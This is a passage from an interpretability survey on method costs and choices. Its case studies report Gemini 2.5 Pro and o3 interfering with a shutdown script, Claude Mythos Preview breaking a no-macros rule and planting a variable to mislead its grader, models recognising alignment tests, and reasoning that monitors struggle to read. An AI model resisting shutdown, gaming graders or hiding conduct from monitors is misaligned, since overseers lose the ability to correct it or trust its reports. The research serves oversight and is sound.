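A university group could run the smaller projects. The table combines GPU hours from *Transcoder Adapters*, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders. The GPUs differ in speed, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

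| Tool | Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for one layer | Typical run | 3 (H200) |
| Transcoders for all layers | Gemma 3 4B | 28 (H200) |
| Cross-layer transcoder | GPT-2 Small | 41 (H100) |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Llama 3.2 1B | 141 (H100) |
| Transcoder adapters | 7B reasoning model | 216 (A100) |
| Transcoder adapters | QwQ-32B | 603 (H200) |
| Natural language autoencoder, reinforcement learning only | Gemma 3 27B | 576 (H100) |

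A successful final run can be a small part of a project's total compute. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, training runs and sweeps on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 H200-hours, more than ten times as long as training one set of transcoders for the whole model. Saving activations for one evaluation took another 75 H200-hours, and tracing circuits took 65. An estimate based only on the training formula would leave out all of this, as well as the extra work of labelling the features.

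### Why cross-layer transcoders get expensive

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it can write to. With L layers, F features per layer and a residual stream of dimension d, the encoders have LdF parameters and the decoders have dF·L(L + 1)/2. The total therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

For the Llama 3.2 1B cross-layer transcoder in *CLT-Forge*, this is about 20 billion parameters, or 16 times the size of the model. A cross-layer transcoder for an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, also with 32 features per residual stream dimension, would need about 300 billion. Ordinary transcoders for all 32 layers would need 34 billion.

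In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed to train cross-layer transcoders by skipping inactive features, so the number of operations grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also shortened training by starting from single-layer dictionaries. All the parameters still had to be stored, so they split the decoders across many devices. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, they trained single-layer tools and dictionaries covering four selected layers.

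Cross-layer transcoders have more parameters than single-layer ones, but McDougall and colleagues found that they produced sparser attribution graphs, so a person has fewer features to read.

### Paying for every token

Some tools take little compute to train but a lot to run, or the other way round. The table estimates how much compute each adds per token for the 8-billion-parameter model, using the SAE from the worked budget, and compares it with the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations the model itself needs to process the token.

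| Tool | Operations per token | Share of the model's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| SAE encoder on one layer | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 7% |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | 8 × 10¹² | 50,000% |

An NLA takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and the verbalizer is as large as the model under study. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a transcript of about 10,000 tokens the practical limit for a full reading, and they rule out running an NLA on every token during a model's reinforcement learning.

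Training an NLA also has diminishing returns. The fraction of variance explained rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal improvement needs several times as many steps as the last. On Gemma 3 27B, 36 hours of training on 16 H100s after the supervised warm start raised it from 0.38 to 0.71. An activation oracle can save money for a user who only wants to ask questions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, a simpler form of pretraining, in which the oracle reproduces the text just before an activation, was often competitive with starting from an NLA.

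### Whether circuits get worse with size

Attribution patching agreed much less with exact patching on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model than on a small one, but lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse circuits. The table gives MIB's CMD scores for EAP-IG-inputs, the path-averaged method that did best overall. Lower scores are better, and a dash means no reported result.

| Task | GPT-2 Small (0.1B) | Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | Gemma-2 (2B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) |
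|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient (IOI) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy questions | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The largest model has the best score on IOI but the worst on the other two tasks, although the multiple-choice test set contains only 50 questions. Size may matter more on harder tasks, but the four models also differ in architecture and training, so these results can't isolate the effect of size. The largest of the four has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

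MIB has no scores at that size for exact edge patching, which was too slow, or for mask learning, which didn't fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU even with one example at a time. Splitting the model across several GPUs might make mask learning possible, but exact patching needs many more machines or fewer candidate edges.

### How much compute an SAE throws away

Inserting an SAE can make a model predict text as badly as one trained with far less compute. The estimate relies on scaling laws, which describe the loss of a well-trained model as roughly

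L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from fitting the curve to a series of models. If inserting the SAE raises the loss from L to L′, the equivalent fraction of compute is

C′/C = [(L − E) / (L′ − E)]^(1/α).

Suppose E is 1.7, α is 0.15, and the SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1. The fraction is (0.3/0.4)^6.67, or about 0.15, so a 0.1 rise in loss is equivalent to losing about 85% of the training compute.

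Many papers report "loss recovered" instead, which compares the SAE with setting the activations to zero:

(L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L).

Zeroing the whole residual stream halfway through a model nearly destroys the model. If the resulting loss L₀ is 12, the same SAE recovers 99%. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this baseline makes SAEs look much better than they are. Bushnaq knew of no better result than the 0.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE and guessed that most others would score between 0.01 and 0.1. Those figures are for one SAE in one layer. Tracing a circuit of SAE features means inserting several SAEs, which could degrade the model more.

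Some researchers who replied to the post agreed that loss recovered is misleading but doubted that effective compute is a practical replacement, because the right scaling curve is hard to find. In the example, lowering E from 1.7 to 1.5 doubles the answer from 0.15 to 0.30. A user without a series of smaller models trained in the same way has to use a curve from a different model family.

The result also depends on the SAE's location in the model. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raise the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even when the proportional reconstruction errors are similar. All later layers depend on the stream, while one block contributes only a small part of it. If a residual-stream SAE scores lower than an MLP SAE, that may therefore be weak evidence that it was trained less well.

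Another objection was that an SAE can be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, so its value on practical tasks matters more. Bushnaq accepts that good reconstruction isn't enough, since the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly. A score of 0.1 also doesn't mean that the SAE has missed 90% of the concepts. Part of the damage may come from small errors that disrupt later layers, and missing a few rare but important features could have a similar effect on the loss.

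A simpler alternative is to report the rise in loss itself, alongside the model's original loss and any baseline. The baseline can change a score noticeably. One GPT-2 SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recovered 91.5% of the loss relative to zero ablation and 87.6% relative to mean ablation. Scores also depend on which tokens are included, and this may differ between SAE collections. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen Scope removes unusually large activations without specifying the threshold.

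### Long prompts

The 2N rule leaves out the attention scores, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, they add about 262,000 operations to the processing of each token for every token in the prompt. On a prompt of about 61,000 tokens, they take as much compute as the rest of the forward pass.

Patching individual positions becomes slow much sooner as prompts get longer. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,056 heads and MLP blocks. Patching each of them separately at every position of a 20-token prompt takes about two minutes on the A100. With 2,000 tokens, there are 100 times as many patches and each run takes 100 times as long, so the same search takes about 300 hours. Reusing the computation for positions before the patch cuts this time roughly in half. Gradient estimates avoid the repeated runs, but on long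 prompts memory may become the limit before time does.

There is less evidence about quality on long prompts. The GPT-2 SAEs mentioned above were trained only on sequences of 128 tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction on sequences of 1,024. *Transcoder Adapters* uses reasoning traces that average about 7,500 tokens, and a model with the adapters inserted stayed coherent over thousands of generated tokens. But this is an easier test than replacing the MLP blocks, because the original blocks keep running and the adapters only have to supply what fine-tuning changed.

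### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the 2N rule applies only to the parameters that process each token, but memory has to hold all the model's parameters. The model in Tigges and colleagues' neuron study has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. A forward pass therefore takes about as much computation as one in an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, but the weights take up more than ten times as much memory.

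In mixture-of-experts models, a patch can also change which experts the model selects, and the gradient at the original activation doesn't account for that sudden switch. Exact patching does, so it is particularly important for checking gradient estimates on these models. MIB can't measure how much this matters in practice because all of its language models send every token through the same MLP blocks. The neuron study's results are encouraging for the experts' strong activations, but it doesn't test circuit discovery.

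### Agent transcripts

An AI agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, with the important decision in only a few of them. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* narrows the problem by studying the decision at a single position, the first token of the model's response. This approach works only if the investigator knows where the decision happens.

Otherwise, the investigator has to sample tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to 50 tokens from each response in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail someone. The NLA's output indicated that the model suspected a test less often than the model's own responses did. Those responses were several thousand tokens long, and the model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of the text.

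If evidence appears at 40 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including any of them. Sampling 300 tokens raises this to about 95% but takes six times the compute. Both figures assume that the decoder reports the evidence wherever it appears. Here, even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's own statement didn't mention the suspicion, so a larger sample would have solved only part of the problem.

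### When more compute doesn't help

The obvious obstacle to exact patching, mask learning and full NLA readings is the amount of compute they need. More hardware lets a user test more edges, fit a larger mask or describe more tokens, but it doesn't remove the methods' other weaknesses. For example, exact patching still misses interactions when it tests edges one at a time.

A larger SAE takes more compute and can find more features, but it may still poorly reconstruct activations on the text that the user cares about. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. The part of the error that can't be predicted linearly from the activation also seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the rest of the error.

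A different problem with cross-layer transcoders is that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found in a toy model with a known circuit. Suppose the model works out B from A and then C from B. The transcoder's feature for A can write directly to the layer that produces C, so the transcoder doesn't need an active feature for B. The output is still right and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training can favour the wrong explanation. The paper also has preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

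Before training a wider dictionary, a user can compare how well two existing dictionaries of different widths reconstruct the model's activations on the prompts of interest. If both do badly on the same prompts, an even wider one probably will too.

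## Choosing and combining methods in practice

A developer whose model refuses harmless requests could start with almost any of these methods. Published ratings help narrow the choice, although experiments contradict some of them.

### Published ratings

Zhang and colleagues rate six kinds of method for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. They call patching and ablation "causal attribution", and use "gradient detection" for gradient-based scores for tokens, components and weights.

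| Method | Causal strength | Cost | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | Correlational | Low | Activations or weights | Large values may not matter to the behaviour |
| Vocabulary projection | Correlational | Low | Activations, final matrix | Earlier layers may use different directions |
| Probing | Weak | Medium | Activations, labelled data | The model may not use what the probe reads |
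| Gradient detection | Moderate | Medium | Gradients, weights | Only a local estimate; may fail sanity checks |
| Causal attribution | Strong | High | Activations, weights | Expensive; interventions may create artefacts |
| Circuit discovery | Strong | High | Activations, gradients, weights | Depends on the set-up and the contrast pair |

Magnitude analysis ranks components by the size of their values. For example, to find features involved in reasoning, one method ranks SAE features by how often and how strongly they activate around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Magnitude analysis needs no training and no backward pass, but a later layer may cancel out a large activation. It also finds nothing if the chosen texts don't trigger the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter, and they also suggest using gradients and probes to draw up a shortlist for causal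 tests.

Even a highly rated method can produce artefacts. In causal tracing, a form of patching, researchers add random noise to the vectors for, for example, "Space Needle" until the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore one original activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. This pointed to early MLP blocks at the landmark's name and later attention blocks at the end of the prompt. But the noisy vectors don't correspond to any real words, so some of the effects may reflect how the model handles damaged input.

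Mueller and colleagues treat the unit of analysis and the search method as separate choices. They compare units by whether they are fine-grained, form a causal bottleneck, and already exist in the model. A whole layer's output already exists but mixes many concepts. Single neurons are finer and easy to test one by one, but n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, over a million for 20 neurons. Directions that mix neurons can match human concepts better, but finding them requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or an SAE.

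The two choices can also differ in how much causal evidence supports them. An SAE finds its features by correlation, and a circuit search can then test whether those features affect the output. A rating for "SAEs" or "circuits" alone is therefore little help in judging a study that combines them. Mueller and colleagues want researchers to look for new units that offer a better balance between ease of understanding and compute, and that capture more than linear directions can.

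### One table for all the methods

The next table adds the other methods and what each one assumes. The ratings for the survey's six methods come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest are based on experiments described in earlier sections. A dagger marks a rating that benchmark or cost figures contradict or complicate.

| Method | Causal strength | Cost | Access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
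| Reading written reasoning | Weak | Low | Text | The model writes down what influenced it |
| Changing prompts, LIME, Shapley values | Strong for the prompt only | Low to high | Text | The altered prompts are still natural |
| Magnitude analysis | Correlational | Low | Activations | Large values matter |
| Vocabulary projection | Correlational† | Low | Activations, final matrix | The concept has a one-token name |
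| Probing | Weak | Medium† | Activations, labels | The labels don't follow a shortcut |
| SAE and transcoder features | Correlational | High to train, low to use | Activations | Concepts are rarely active directions |
| Activation-to-text decoders | Weak | High | Activations | The decoder reads and doesn't guess |
| Comparing two versions' logits | Correlational | Low | Output scores of both | The change affects word choice |
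| Gradient estimates | Moderate† | Medium† | Gradients | The output changes almost linearly |
| Attribution graphs | Moderate | High to train | Activations, gradients | The replacement model works like the original |
| Steering | Moderate | Low | Writing to activations | The steered state is close to a normal one |
| Patching and ablation | Strong† | High† | Writing to activations | The replacement value is realistic |
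| DAS | Strong† | Medium | Gradients, writing, labelled pairs | The user has named the right variable |
| Circuit discovery | Strong† | High† | Gradients, writing | The contrast pair isolates the behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Shows ability, not mechanism | Medium | Fine-tuning | Training reveals the ability and doesn't create it |
| Influence estimates | Moderate | High | Training data, gradients | The approximations hold for a large model |

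The compute ratings are the least reliable. In the worked budget for an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe and a circuit search with averaged gradients each take less than a minute. Patching every edge takes days, but patching only the 1,056 heads and MLP blocks takes about nine minutes. The compute needed for patching and circuit discovery therefore depends mostly on the number of candidate components or edges. The main expense of a probe is usually labelling the data.

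"Strong" describes the evidence patching gives about a single component, not how well patching ranks components. In the circuit benchmarks, exact patching did better than the gradient estimates in some tests and much worse in others. A circuit can also pass a strong test that dozens of other circuits pass, and DAS can score well by relying on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Vocabulary projection alone gives only correlational evidence, so it deserves a better rating when someone follows it with an intervention, such as the word swaps in the Jacobian lens experiments.

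### An order of decisions

The ratings matter less than asking the right question first. A sensible order is:

1. Write down the question and what will depend on the answer. "Why does the model refuse?" could be about the wording of the prompt, the components responsible or the training examples that taught it to refuse, and each calls for different methods.
2. Strike out the methods that the available access rules out. Check that the access is to the right version of the model.
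3. Choose the cheapest remaining method that could answer the question, counting human hours as well as compute.
4. Before running it, decide which result would refute the hypothesis, and choose a control that should have no effect.
5. If the hypothesis survives, test it again with a method that rests on different assumptions.

Trying a less demanding method first is worthwhile surprisingly often. Suppose it takes c units of time or compute, the more demanding alternative takes e, and the first method settles the question with probability p. Trying it first takes c + (1 − p)e on average, which is less than e whenever p is greater than c/e. Half a day of reading transcripts before a ten-day circuit study is therefore worthwhile if it settles the question more than one time in 20.

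This assumes that the user can tell when a question is settled. If a low-effort method gives a confident wrong answer, the error does more harm than the wasted time. In the sandbagging game, the blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, and classified four of the five models wrongly.

The last step guards against relying on methods that share a weakness. If a probe and an activation-to-text decoder both indicate that a model represents its prompt as a possible test, both may just be responding to test-like wording in the prompt. A second probe at another layer would have the same problem. Rewriting the prompt or steering the model is more informative, because neither depends on correctly reading the concept from the model's activations.

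### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the tests were no longer measuring alignment, because the model had become much better at recognising them. Researchers still needed to know how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

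The least demanding approach is to make the scenarios more realistic, which takes only text access, but this removes only the clues that the researchers notice. Anthropic could also edit the model's activations, so its researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that they found this vector simply by taking the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. After they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

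The random-vector control makes general damage from steering an unlikely cause. But 8% can't be taken as the model's true misalignment rate, because the figure varied with the steering setting and nobody knows which setting best matches ordinary use. The subtraction may have left some suspicion, in which case the true rate would be higher. It may also have removed something else that differed between the two prompts, such as caution around real people, which could have raised or lowered the measured rate.

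A decoder can check part of this. When Anthropic later audited Claude Opus 4.6, it subtracted similar vectors at increasing strengths, up to a tenth of the typical activation size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then analysed those transcripts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. On six of the nine evaluations, the model showed almost no sign of suspicion even without steering. On the other three, suspicion declined steadily as the steering got stronger, both in the model's own text and in the NLA's descriptions. This supports the assumption that subtracting the vector reduces suspicion, which the change in behaviour alone could not show.

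### Claude Opus 4.6 and the wrong language

When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, the investigators had no hypothesis to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it's hard to imagine what they could have asked a supervised tool. They ran the NLA on five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted the languages mentioned in the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language the model later used, starting well before the switch. They hardly mentioned other foreign languages, which rules out the possibility that the NLA just mentions languages often.

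As described earlier, removing the word "vodka" from the Russian transcript didn't stop the switch, and the investigators came to suspect that the cause was training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers. They therefore knew what to search for in the training data, and the search found such pairs.

The evidence is convincing because a decoder, a prompt change and a data search are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. A count of the faulty examples in each language would strengthen it, since a large dataset may contain a few examples of almost any mistake. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model again without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops.

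The decoder may not have been necessary, either. The behaviour that needed explaining was a Russian answer to an English prompt, so someone could have searched the training data for English prompts paired with Russian answers on the first day. The NLA did provide a reason why the model answered in one language rather than another, which that search wouldn't have given. It still makes sense for a team that can search its own training data to try that first, though outside auditors rarely have that option.

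### Shutdown resistance and ambiguous instructions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown script while working through maths problems. This could be a sign of self-preservation. It could also mean that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and prioritised the wrong one.

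In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The team started by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it treated finishing the problems it was given as its main goal. When the team changed the prompt to say explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The same change worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whose activations the team couldn't read.

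A probe for self-preservation would have been a poor place to start. It might well have found the concept, because the prompt mentions shutdown, but that wouldn't have shown why the model acted as it did. The two explanations predict different behavior under a clearer prompt, and testing them takes only text access.

The result doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation. A clear instruction might override a weak tendency, and a model might comply because it recognises the test. Showing that these models resist shutdown for its own sake would require a scenario in which shutdown doesn't stop them from finishing a task. But changing the prompt is a practical way to stop the behaviour in this setting.

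### Two-digit addition on one GPU

Suppose a researcher with one GPU wants to know how Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The weights are public and take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so access rules out few methods. In MIB, the best DAS result for the carry in this model was 65%, so the natural hypothesis that the model stores a carry leaves about a third of the pairs unexplained.

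More training or a more flexible map might raise the score, but the researcher would learn more from the failures. The researcher should first check how many test pairs have the same carry in both sums. If half do, features with no effect would score 50%, and an overall score of 65% would mean a success rate of only 30% on the pairs where the carry differs.

The next step is to choose pairs of sums for which rival explanations predict different answers. The model may combine a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit instead of using a carry. In one possible pair, 17 + 25 = 42 is the original sum and 31 + 48 = 79 is the source of the swapped features.

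| Answer after the swap | What the features seem to hold |
|---|---|
| 42 | Nothing that the model uses here |
| 32 | The carry |
| 82 | The rough size of the total |
| 79 | The whole answer |

The result in the third row is expected because 82 is the closest number to 79 that ends in 2. MIB's score would count 42, 82 and 79 as equal failures, although each would lead to a different next experiment. If most failures are 82, the researcher should replace the carry hypothesis. If the failures are spread over many numbers, the swap may be disrupting the model.

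A second test shouldn't depend on the directions that DAS learned. The researcher can patch each of the 1,056 heads and MLP blocks, which takes about nine minutes for 100 pairs of 20-token prompts on an A100. The replacement values should come from sums that don't carry but have the same last digit. If a component only passes on the carry, patching it should lower answers that need a carry by exactly ten and leave other answers unchanged. If patching a component makes every answer less accurate, the component probably has a more general function.

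If neither hypothesis fits, using a ready-made dictionary is a better next step than training an SAE, which takes 30 GPU-hours for one layer. The researcher could also examine the neurons directly, which needs no training, though people disagree about how easy neurons are to interpret. If nothing improves on 65%, the experiment supports the claim that some features control the carry in some sums, but not the broader claim that the model "uses a carry".

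### Google DeepMind's turn to simple methods

On December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had given up the goal of reverse-engineering models nearly completely and would instead try to directly solve specific safety problems that suited its skills. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and using more complex methods only after these have failed.

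The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. The team still welcomes curiosity-driven work, but Nanda says they aim to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task that could confirm what they have found.

Much of the reasoning comes from the team's experience with SAEs. In the first half of 2024, the team improved SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned far more once it tested them on practical tasks. According to Nanda, SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the user already knows which concept they are interested in. This fits the results of AxBench and the probing studies, and it's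 a useful rule for choosing between these methods.

Nanda and colleagues argue that more researchers who share their goals should take the pragmatic approach. They don't say that everyone should stop trying to reverse-engineer models, and they accept that reverse-engineering might work with more time and investment.

### Anthropic's shift of priorities

Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but during 2026 it shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research into how models think and generalise.

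Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading written reasoning, the method in the table that needs the least compute, may therefore be getting weaker just as there is more to catch. Lindsey says that this also makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

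Such monitoring would need to find cases like this one from Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script indicating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described the variable as a way to mislead whatever was grading the task.

The other pressure comes from real incidents. When a model attacks an outside system or tries to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do, investigators need to know how it interpreted the situation. Lindsey says the team has recently put a lot of work into such investigations.

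Unlike most users, both laboratories can modify the activations of their own frontier models, search the training data and train new tools at scale. An outside auditor who wants to use a decoder, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, may find that none exists for the model under study. Google DeepMind's advice to start with prompting and reading is easier to follow with limited access.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

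Some researchers think this turn towards practical results is a mistake. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that prompting doesn't, so if researchers keep only the work that beats prompting, they will drop the work that produces understanding. The essay also argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the decoder may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

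One researcher who replied to Google DeepMind's announcement objected more broadly that major scientific advances often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its later uses. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risks from AI considerably even if they never solve the whole problem.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold information it can't put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it. A decoder's failure to mention a trigger therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has none. Decoders also don't reveal the algorithm a model uses or how it combines information across layers.

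Reverse-engineering can't provide that assurance yet either. Its supporters' case depends on partial explanations eventually adding up to a complete one, which nobody has shown for a large language model. Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs shows that a team can spend a long time improving a technical score without knowing whether it is getting closer to a complete explanation. But a researcher can pursue full understanding and still use practical tasks to check progress, so the two approaches conflict mainly over how soon the work has to produce practical results.

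Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on the larger goal. The names it lists include Mueller, Geiger and Sharkey, whose work supplied many of the tests in the table, and Bushnaq, one of the sharper critics of how researchers score SAEs.
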